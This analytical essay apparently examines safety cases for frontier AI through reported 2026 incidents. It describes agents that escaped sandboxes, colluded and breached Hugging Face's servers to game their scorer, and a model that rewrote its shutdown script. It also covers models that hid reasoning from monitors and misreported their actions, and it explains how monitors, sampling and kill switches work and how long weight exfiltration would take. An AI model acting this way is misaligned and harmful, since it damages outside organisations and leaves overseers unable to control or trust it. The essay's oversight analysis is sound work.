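A lower number means better predictions. Pachocki puts it at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, as they usually are, a typical probability for the correct token rose from about 37 percent at 0.99 to 45 percent at 0.8. Small differences in perplexity can therefore come with very large differences in what a model can do.

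The measure has a serious gap, which Pachocki acknowledges. It covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses later improvements such as step-by-step reasoning. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure, although almost three years separated them. A ceiling slightly above GPT-4's level could have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. The other evaluations would have to cover what this measure misses, but they may miss abilities that nobody thought to test.

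Comparing companies is also difficult. Mint's *Explained* (2026) lists differences in training and test data among the weaknesses that Pachocki admits. The Greek technology site Infocom reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. It adds that Altman and Brockman leave open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have. Pachocki had earlier proposed that developers stop at a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a "concrete milestone". International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters' finding that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the ceiling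 a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot".

Westover's objection to waiting for danger also applies here. He compares waiting to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. As a stopgap, he suggests rules that apply immediately, such as barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or limiting the computing power they spend on it. These rules don't require anyone to judge a safety case. But they slow progress without limiting the level it eventually reaches, so by themselves they don't keep models within the range the safeguards can handle.

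A ceiling could do that if developers set it low enough. They would need to know the capability level at which each safeguard fails, and leave a margin for abilities that appear between tests. Altman and Brockman's proposal doesn't yet give such a level for any safeguard.

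## Security and containment as a substitute for verified alignment

The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence of how capable a model must be before containment fails. Containing a model and protecting it from theft are separate tasks, and each contributes something different to a safety case.

### Keeping thieves out and keeping the model in

A developer's monitoring, filters and shutdown controls work only on copies of the model that run on the developer's computers. A thief who has the weights can run a copy without these controls and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The rest of the safety case therefore depends on protecting the weights from theft. A developer would need this protection even if it had verified that its model was aligned, because a thief could undo the alignment.

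Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that someone steals a model, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the stolen copy leads to a catastrophe. Theft then adds a yearly risk of

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

That is 1 in 100,000, the whole of the threshold that Wasil and colleagues proposed, however good the developer's sandbox is.

Containment is meant to guard against a misaligned model that pursues its task, or some goal of its own, by means its developers did not authorize. It does not prevent harm through the channels the model is allowed to use. Even a perfectly confined model could write code with a hidden flaw, which staff would then use outside the sandbox.

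### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent could find and exploit software flaws. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that block such activity in its products. Containment therefore had to provide nearly all the protection, which is the situation the argument for organizational assurance describes.

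OpenAI believed that each agent was working alone in a sandbox, with no access to the internet or the other agents. It wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had tested and validated the sandbox. But the sandboxes all relied on one shared internal service, so they were less separate than they looked.

On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate. By July 13 these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

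Most of the agents on the board seem to have had tasks they could not solve. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents looked for a way to fool the program that scored them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how that program worked. But OpenAI's version of the program did not include the check they were trying to get around, so the attack did not raise their scores.

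Many agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing still joined it quickly, though a few refused. According to OpenAI, one agent hesitated over running unauthorized code and then went ahead after another agent told it to. This also limits alignment tests, since testing one agent alone reveals little about what hundreds will do when they can influence each other.

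OpenAI reported in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They went from the first server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. They took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's product. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

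Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It cut off the agents' access on July 13, according to Philipp Dubach's summary of its timeline. On July 16 it disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose it was, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

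OpenAI learned of its role on July 20, twelve days after its agents first reached the internet that month. It found out because of a July 19 alert about unusual activity inside its own network, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a research cluster.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, responders traced an alert from a security tool to the cybersecurity evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After an outage on July 4, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the evaluations on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

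The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but had not switched them on for these evaluations.

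When OpenAI later ran the evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The same reduction would have left at most about seven of the 700 attackers. This estimate is rough because the agents recruited each other, and a group of seven might never have grown. But a few agents found the key weaknesses, and the others followed.

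AI as Normal Technology describes a split in which cybersecurity specialists have mostly blamed the incident on a lack of basic precautions, while many AI safety researchers see a failure of alignment. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to talk of "rogue" models, since the agents were pursuing the task they had been given, and said that very few people understand the limits of sandboxing (quoted in Common Dreams, *Calls for Guardrails Grow*). Both diagnoses fit the facts, because aligned agents would not have exploited the weakness and a better-run company would probably have stopped misaligned agents in June.

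Researchers nonetheless expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

The evidence for this history is uneven. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Their remit did not cover how OpenAI investigated the incident or what it planned to fix. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI itself, though it is credible because it reflects badly on the company.

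### Other escapes in 2026

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had also breached three real organizations during cybersecurity evaluations. It had misconfigured some of the evaluations, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine also reported the three breaches. Malicious software that one of the models had published ran on 15 systems. A careful inspection could have caught this ordinary mistake, but the models had been acting on it for months before the public heard of it.

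The escape at OpenAI on September 20 was much smaller, although it came after the company had tightened its controls. A model in training had to identify the writer of a blog post and could not find enough information with its search tool. According to *Durum ciddi*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, the model got past the network restrictions and put questions to an outside chatbot. After a trial question, it sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and the other four were about ways to get further access to the internet. The model never identified the writer and said so in its final answer.

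This time OpenAI's monitors raised a highest-priority alert within 12 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and engineers had to end the run by hand, Arutz Sheva reported, citing Fortune. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found earlier attempts of the same kind, some of which its systems had failed to detect properly.

OpenAI has since notified dozens of third parties that its models may have bypassed their security or disrupted their services, according to a company statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *What Also Happened*. He also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are together examining tens of thousands of security incidents. Calculating a rate of escape would require knowing how many runs the companies searched and how serious each incident was, but these numbers do show that what happened in July was not an isolated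 case.

### The October break-in at Anthropic

The best recent evidence about theft comes from an authorized attempt to break into Anthropic, which pays outside researchers who find flaws in its systems. Researchers at Cathedral, an American security start-up founded by former members of the government's DOGE cost-cutting office, spent a few days trying to break in directly and failed. They then used AI agents, which took less than 12 hours to find a way in through business software made by other companies, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* (2026).

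Cathedral says it reached meeting transcripts, salary data and internal messages, including some about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access only to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had shut off the access the same day. It accused Cathedral of breaking the program's rules by not revealing everything it had done.

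Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and considered them serious, according to Inc. Russia, which cites the Washington Post. He thought they exposed a gap in how Anthropic deals with its software suppliers. According to Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026), the Post also reported that researchers from another firm, Hacktron AI, entered OpenAI's internal systems in July through flaws in its developer community.

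If Anthropic's account is right, Cathedral did not get past the barriers around the weights. But it may not have tried to steal the weights, and it had little time. A state could spend months on the attempt, bribe or threaten employees, place its own people inside the company and tamper with equipment from suppliers. An unnamed senior American official said that if a start-up could get in, Chinese organizations would probably not find it very difficult.

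To resist such an attacker, a company would have to protect its weights even after the attacker had taken over its ordinary office systems, and even if one of its engineers was helping. The October break-in does not show that Anthropic could do this.

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, goes further in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* and considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. He offers no proof, but a developer that wants to rely on its security would need evidence that this isn't happening, which may be hard to get because a successful theft might leave no trace.

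Westover shares the worry about theft but sees a possible case for continuing development for now. Companies might do better to continue until their models are good enough to help secure their systems, and then pause to do that work. That plan depends on nobody stealing the models or methods in the meantime.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI began tightening its controls before September. For Astra, the model it was then preparing for release, it introduced isolated testing environments, limits on network access and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Across its research systems, it strengthened the isolation of untrusted code, reduced permanent access rights and removed potentially vulnerable shared services. It also required monitoring for all reinforcement learning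 training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

OpenAI banned live internet connections during training after the September escape. The Insider reported in an article on OpenAI's stopping system that training resumed under this ban on October 1. According to its November account, OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape or to contact agents they should not be able to reach. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that research jobs in which a model acts as an agent also need an approved safety case.

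Removing the connection is a bigger change than filtering it more strictly, because it greatly narrows what an inspector has to establish. If the connection is only filtered, the inspector has to establish that every permitted use is harmless, including uses nobody has thought of. Once it is removed, the inspector only has to establish that no path exists, and the answer depends less on how clever the model is. This is still difficult in a large computing cluster, and the September model found a path that OpenAI had overlooked.

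OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI ran the test itself, and Diario TI reports that nobody has published an independent validation.

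Another reason for caution is that OpenAI, while investigating the incident, had used hindsight to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behavior involved. If the new system inherited those improvements, the replay tested it on behavior it had already been adjusted to catch. The September case is better evidence because the monitors caught a new kind of escape while it was happening. But it is a single case, and the monitors had missed earlier attempts.

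The attacks by OpenAI's own models can provide stronger evidence if there are enough of them. If 300 attempts all failed, the 3/n rule would support a claim that fewer than 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, provided the attempts resemble what a misaligned model would do. A period without escapes since October would support much less, because two months without an escape would give only a 50% chance of another two under Littlewood and Strigini's formula.

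### The record against the five tests

The July evaluation was close to a worst case because the models were highly persistent, their safeguards had been removed, and the task required them to attack software. A sandbox meant to replace verified alignment has to hold in these conditions, and this one did not. OpenAI can fairly say that its public products run under more safeguards. That supports having several barriers, but it does not show that the sandbox was adequate.

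The barriers also depended on each other and on the shared service. The message board preserved agents' progress between runs, so one agent could use credentials and discoveries that another had left behind, which made several barriers much easier to get past. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that security controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another. There was some sign of progress in September, when the monitoring still worked even though the isolation failed.

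Before July, OpenAI thought it had verified its sandbox. It had tested the sandbox against the threat as it then understood it, which did not include a large group of agents pooling what they learned. Engineers can in principle check a network's rules, as the third test requires, but they have to know which threats to check them against. The agents' capabilities had outgrown OpenAI's earlier testing, so the sandbox also failed the fifth test.

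In the July incident, OpenAI took 12 days to recognize an attack that had spread across several of Hugging Face's clusters in 13 hours. In the September incident, a person was looking at the problem within 15 minutes. However, an alert only protects people if someone can then stop the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both overrated their containment, but this doesn't show that adequate containment is impossible. Many of the failures of 2026 had ordinary causes that a company can fix, such as monitors left off, a misconfigured test or an alert that nobody passed on. Other barriers also limited the harm. Hugging Face ended the July attack with its own defenses before OpenAI knew about it, and Anthropic's weights apparently stayed safe in October.

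A developer cannot rely on another company's defenses in its own safety case, since the next company a model attacks may have weaker ones. For a training run with no live connection, the developer could now make a reasonable case that a model will stay inside the sandbox if it is no more capable than the models that have already attacked it. The case would be stronger if outsiders ran the attacks and published how many they had tried. The case would lapse when training produced a more capable model, or when employees began using the model with internet access.

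## Shutdown capacity as a substitute for verified alignment

If a developer could always stop a model before it caused harm, the developer would not need to know beforehand whether the model was aligned. The developer could run the model, watch it, and switch it off when something went wrong. But it is difficult to notice a problem and shut the model down in time.

### Three steps and a deadline

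Someone or something has to detect a problem, a person or a program has to decide to stop the model, and the stop has to take effect. Shutdown prevents serious harm only if

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(stop) < t(harm)

Here t(harm) runs from the model's first dangerous action to the point after which stopping the model no longer helps.

OpenAI has published a figure for each step. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said that it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Control Room, the stopping system that OpenAI announced in November, blocks further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The total is

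30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 1 hour

The first two figures are targets, not measurements. The first also counts time from when the monitoring system flags a concern, which may be well after the model's first dangerous action.

Shutting the agents down within an hour would have been fast enough in July's attack on Hugging Face. In OpenAI's replay of the attack, staff could have taken their full half hour to respond to the alert and still had about 30 hours before the breach. But after the breach, the agents spread across several of Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours, and agents working 15 times as fast would need only about 52 minutes.

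Copying a model's weights could take even less time. A trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, a complete copy would leave the building in about 13 minutes, before the first alert was due. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the same copy would take about nine days. Containment can thus leave enough time for a shutdown, but a safety case that relies on this can't count containment and shutdown as independent barriers.

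### Who decides to stop

Deciding whether to stop the run was the slowest step in the September escape. The run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, according to CIOL, an Indian technology site. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said that the failure of the automatic stop had led to confusion about whether anyone should stop the run.

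OpenAI has since automated one decision of this kind. Work now stops if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). If the monitors meet their target, the worst-case delay before work stops falls from an hour to about half an hour. The rule works well because a training run has no legitimate reason to be online, so there is little to discuss before stopping it.

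Most warning signs are more ambiguous. Suppose that 100 sessions in a million are dangerous, and that a monitor catches 99 percent of them but also flags 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones. It will raise 99 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. A program that stopped the model at every alarm would stop it needlessly about ten times for each justified stop, and staff who had to review every alarm would get used to finding nothing. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how many false alerts have led to interventions, so outsiders can't tell how closely its monitors match this example.

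### What Control Room covers

Control Room carries out a stop once someone has ordered it. It covers the models that run on OpenAI's research infrastructure, including those that generate output for training, evaluation and data processing. A research job can obtain output from a model only while it has permission, and Control Room can withdraw that permission without relying on the job's own code. Raj reports that OpenAI considers this code unsuitable for critical safety protections because it is decentralized and changes often.

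If Control Room goes down, the research systems refuse all requests for output. This design is sensible because a model that merely disabled the service would also stop itself. When OpenAI announced the system, this protection was working for frontier models, and the company expected to extend it to the remaining research work within days.

OpenAI is trying to reduce the 35 seconds to zero. That would barely change the total, since 35 seconds is less than 1 percent of an hour. The reduction would matter more if detection and decision also took only seconds.

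Nobody has published an independent test of Control Room, and CIOL reports that OpenAI has given no figures on how often it has used the system to end a job. Outsiders could test its ordinary reliability by starting harmless jobs, ordering stops at random times and measuring the delay. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 stops without a failure would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. This would provide little evidence that the system could stop a model that was trying to get around it, so the testers would also need to attack the system.

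Blocking a model's output doesn't undo what the model has already done. According to CIOL, the research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. A program that the model had written and started could presumably keep running too, along with anything the model had placed on other companies' computers. A shutdown switch at OpenAI could not have removed the code that its agents ran on Hugging Face's servers in July.

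### Harm that no monitor notices

The hour applies only to problems that the monitors detect. If they miss one, nobody gives the order to stop. The chance that shutdown fails is

P(failure) = P(missed) + P(noticed) × P(too late | noticed)

If the monitors miss 1 dangerous episode in 20, and staff stop the model too late in 1 of every 50 that the monitors notice, the total is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069

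or about 7 percent. Eliminating every delay would bring this down only to 5 percent.

OpenAI's monitoring works in stages, according to Diario TI. Simple detectors flag suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity for an AI reviewer, which reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. A second AI system can then read the agent's whole history. For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the transcript with network records to determine whether to alert a person.

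OpenAI is still studying whether the first detectors recognize unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. As a precaution, it also sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the traffic that they don't flag. If the detectors miss some kind of misbehavior completely, and a model does it n times, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one instance is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

assuming that OpenAI samples each instance separately. The chance is 5 percent for a single instance, 51 percent for 14 and 95 percent for 59. Random sampling is therefore a good way to discover habits, such as cheating on tasks, but it would probably miss one decisive act.

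Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, which left gaps such as the July evaluations. Diario TI reports that OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Coverage is less complete for less capable models.

### Copies and customers

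A developer has almost no capacity to shut down a model from the day it publishes the weights, because it cannot switch off published copies any more than stolen ones. When OpenAI delayed the release of an open model in July 2025, Altman cited this as a reason for caution, saying the company could not take the weights back once they were out (reported by Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*).

Developers also give their models to outside testers. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked another organization's system because a testing company had misconfigured something, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A developer that relies on shutdown needs testers who can detect and stop a dangerous run as quickly as the developer can.

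Control Room does not cover the models that OpenAI's customers use. Raj reports that the systems serving those models are more centralized and already have their own means of taking a model down. Shutting down a customer model may be technically easier than stopping scattered research jobs, but the consequences are harder to accept. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent cases, switching it off without warning may harm patients. OpenAI then has to weigh that harm against a danger it hasn't confirmed, which takes time.

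A developer can make the decision to shut down a model easier by keeping an older, weaker model ready to take over, and by requiring customers who do critical work to practice working without AI. It can also shut off only the affected accounts, which would work against a criminal using one account but not against a flaw that arose in training, because every copy of the model has that flaw.

### Monitors need something to read

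Shutdown is supposed to make verifying alignment unnecessary, but how well monitors detect a problem depends partly on another property of the model, its monitorability. This is how clearly the model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, shows what it is about to do.

Readable reasoning can also let monitors detect problems sooner. If a model's reasoning includes a plan to search for passwords, a monitor can raise an alarm before the search begins. A monitor that sees only actions has to wait for the search and then work out whether it was part of the task. So when a model's reasoning becomes less informative, t(detect) grows, even if monitors eventually catch just as many problems.

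Recent models appear to be getting harder to monitor through their chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, wrote down less when it knew that someone was reading. OpenAI found that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, showed more signs of recognizing evaluations, and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Mowshowitz quotes these findings from OpenAI's test report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and expects this kind of monitoring to lose most of its value soon in the cases that matter. He grants that, for now, monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

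The tests show that the model can hide its reasoning, but they don't establish that it does so in ordinary work. Still, a safety case that assumes the model is misaligned also has to assume that the model would use this ability.

A model's written reasoning may mislead even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's actual motives or goals. Pachocki told the magazine that OpenAI was aware of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. That is a claim about how training shapes the model, so a shutdown argument that relies on it still needs the kind of evidence the argument was meant to replace.

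Future models may also have less need to write down their reasoning. Brockman has said that reading this reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their computing without showing it, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

Some detection methods don't rely on the model's written reasoning. A network sensor can register a forbidden connection whatever the model writes, which is another strength of the automatic stop for training runs that reach the internet. The detectors that inspect internal activity also work without written reasoning, though researchers must first know which patterns to look for. These methods make shutdown less dependent on the model, but they cover fewer kinds of harm. For example, a network sensor would miss a flaw hidden in the model's code.

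### Models that interfere with the switch

In 2025, the testing company Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes rewrote the script meant to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown, according to Antena 3's *Cercetatorii susțin ca Chatgpt o3 a ocolit oprirea sa într-un test controlat*. But the researchers used OpenAI's API, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards, so the model might behave differently in ChatGPT.

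It is also unclear what such behavior reveals about a model's motives. The model was partway through a series of math problems and may have treated the shutdown as another obstacle to finishing them. The motive makes little difference to the person trying to stop it. The practical lesson is to keep the switch where the model can't change it, as OpenAI has tried to do with Control Room.

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, went further in September 2025 and called for kill switches built into the computing clusters themselves. He argued that much safety work is in software and assumes "that you can pull the plug on the hardware", as reported in TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware*. Such a switch could still work after a model had taken over the software around it. A takeover like that is a realistic concern, because in July OpenAI's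 agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

But hardware only makes the last step faster or more reliable. Even a perfect switch is useless if nobody sees a reason to use it, and avoiding suspicion would probably be easier for a misaligned model that could plan ahead than defeating the switch.

### Stopping a model from outside the company

When a developer fails to stop its model, outsiders may not know which developer to contact. For a week after Hugging Face cut off the July attack, neither company knew whose agents were behind it, so even an official with authority to order a shutdown would not have known whom to order. Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, and the agents could still have attacked others.

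Legal powers to stop a model are still mostly proposals. The Office of Rep. Lieu reported that American lawmakers were stepping up efforts in August 2026 to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Anthropic's draft bill would require a court order, and even a judge who needed only a day would take 24 times as long as OpenAI's hour. Courts may be able to stop a training run planned for next month, but in an emergency the quickest action has to come from the developer or whoever operates the computers. A law could help by requiring both to have a tested way of stopping a model and giving them a government office to call at any hour.

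There is little research on how well companies have prepared. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), part of its comparison of AI companies, reports that one company had held a full live emergency drill within the past year and had a written plan with thresholds for action, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. These arrangements address the deciding step by settling in advance who may order a stop and when.

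The industry's written safety frameworks are much weaker overall. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them against a long list of criteria, and the median company received 18 percent. A company that matched the highest score any company achieved on each criterion would have received 54 percent. These scores cover risk management as a whole, so they don't measure how well a company would respond to an emergency. Even a company with an excellent framework might never have practiced its response.

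Drills would provide better evidence if companies held enough of them. They would have to be unannounced, include nights and weekends, and run from the first alert until the model had stopped. Under the formula that Littlewood and Strigini used for a developer's record, one successful drill supports only a two-in-three chance that the next will succeed. A company would need 48 successful drills in a row to bring the chance of failure down to 1 in 50, the figure assumed for each barrier in the earlier example.

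## Governance and independent checks as a substitute for verified alignment

A company's managers decide whether it holds such drills, how much it spends on monitoring, and when it resumes a paused run. Governance is the set of rules for making those decisions. It affects how much protection the barriers give, though it is not a barrier itself.

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but it had not switched them on for those evaluations. Suppose a barrier fails 1 time in 50 when it is on, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone has left it off. The chance that it gives no protection is

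0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118

or about 12 percent, six times the barrier's own failure rate. Perfect governance would bring this back to 2 percent, but no lower.

### Who may start a training run, and who must stop it

OpenAI's guidelines of September 28, 2026 have a technical half, which covers training data, sandboxes and monitors, and an operational half, which covers people. According to IT之家, several senior managers should review the safety case for a training run, and each should be able to veto the run. The reviewers include the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

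A head of safety with a veto can stop a run even if everyone else wants it to go ahead. This is stricter than OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, which deals mainly with deployment safeguards and lets leadership reject the internal safety group's advice.

How much the extra reviewers add depends on what they read. Suppose each of three reviewers notices 60 percent of the serious flaws that a safety case reveals. If they work independently, all three miss such a flaw only 0.4³, or about 6 percent, of the time. But if the document leaves out 3 in 10 serious flaws altogether, the chance that a flaw gets through is

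0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4³ ≈ 0.34

A fourth reviewer would lower this only to about 32 percent. OpenAI also wants dissents and "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a project has failed and try to explain why. These could help more than another reviewer's signature because they may reveal flaws the document omits.

An outsider could check who signed a safety case, but a veto that nobody has ever used is hard to interpret, because every run may have deserved approval or nobody may have dared to object. An auditor would learn more by interviewing the reviewers in private, or by submitting a deliberately flawed safety case to see whether anyone rejects it. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would extend the veto to the board and to technical staff, so that it isn't concentrated at one level of management.

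The senior managers in charge of a run should also be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to spend time on safety, but also a reason to report fewer incidents. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI should count a model's attempt at misbehavior as an incident even if a barrier stopped it. That would make the record more informative, though a manager whose bonus depended on a low count might resist this rule. Performance reviews are normally confidential, so outsiders would have to ask for the criteria and for examples of how incidents had affected someone's pay or promotion.

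Finally, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This would be the easiest of the three for outsiders to check, since they could trigger alerts on harmless runs and leave them unanswered. But the rule would not have stopped the September escape, in which a person acknowledged the alert quickly and the run continued anyway. OpenAI expects staff to pause a run if they can't dismiss an alarm within 30 minutes. Automating that pause could close the gap, though it would also stop more runs needlessly.

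Two other proposals would help later investigations. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, so an auditor could trust that nothing had been changed or removed since they were stored. OpenAI also wants to be able to trace every use of a misaligned model's output, because a model may write training data for other models or grade their answers, and its faults could persist in those models after it is no longer used.

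### Pauses and a withheld release

OpenAI has stopped work several times since July. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that could run code or use tools to reach the internet. According to Help Net Security, the new security requirements caused significant costs and delays, and many workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to safer environments. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not just a reaction to the Hugging Face attack.

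OpenAI's most impressive decision was to hold back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it carried out training and evaluations on a smaller scale, tested its safeguards and looked for more evidence of alignment. A safety case needs this kind of governance, which stops work when evidence is missing. OpenAI lifted the hold on August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 20, a model in training got past its network isolation, so OpenAI's containment still had a flaw despite the evidence that had satisfied the company in August.

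At the end of September, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. She said it was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

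In this case, OpenAI's tests found a problem, and its managers decided not to release the model because of it. However, Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Customers dislike an assistant that misreports what it has done, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold it. A model that customers love and that misbehaves only in rare situations would be a harder test of OpenAI's governance. OpenAI has also kept the base model and hopes to train future models from it, so it has given up only one version.

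Anthropic has paused work as well. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Most of these decisions followed an incident or a bad test result, so they are good evidence that managers will act on a problem they can see. They are much weaker evidence that managers would stop when poor tests showed no problem. The public also hears about pauses more often than about decisions to continue. To judge how reliably a company stops, an auditor would need a list of every time someone inside recommended stopping and what the managers did next.

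### A dropped pledge and a late report

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

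Whether Anthropic stops depends partly on how close its rivals are, which has no bearing on whether its own model is safe. Its promise to stop is also weakest in a close race, when managers face the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic could reply that a pledge it would not keep is worse than none, but without the pledge a safety case cannot assume that Anthropic would stop in a close race.

The pauses in August show that Anthropic can stop some work without the pledge. They also show why a voluntary commitment is hard to rely on, since the company chooses when to stop and can rewrite its own rules for stopping. A safety case that depends on a halting condition needs one that the developer cannot change during the work, such as one set by a law or a license.

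Governance also determines whether people outside the company hear about a danger in time to protect themselves. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI knew about this in August, at least a month later, but did not report it to Australia until September 10, after a further delay of between 10 and 40 days. A company may reasonably want to confirm what happened before it alarms a government, but a short warning that it was still investigating would have let officials start checking their own systems.

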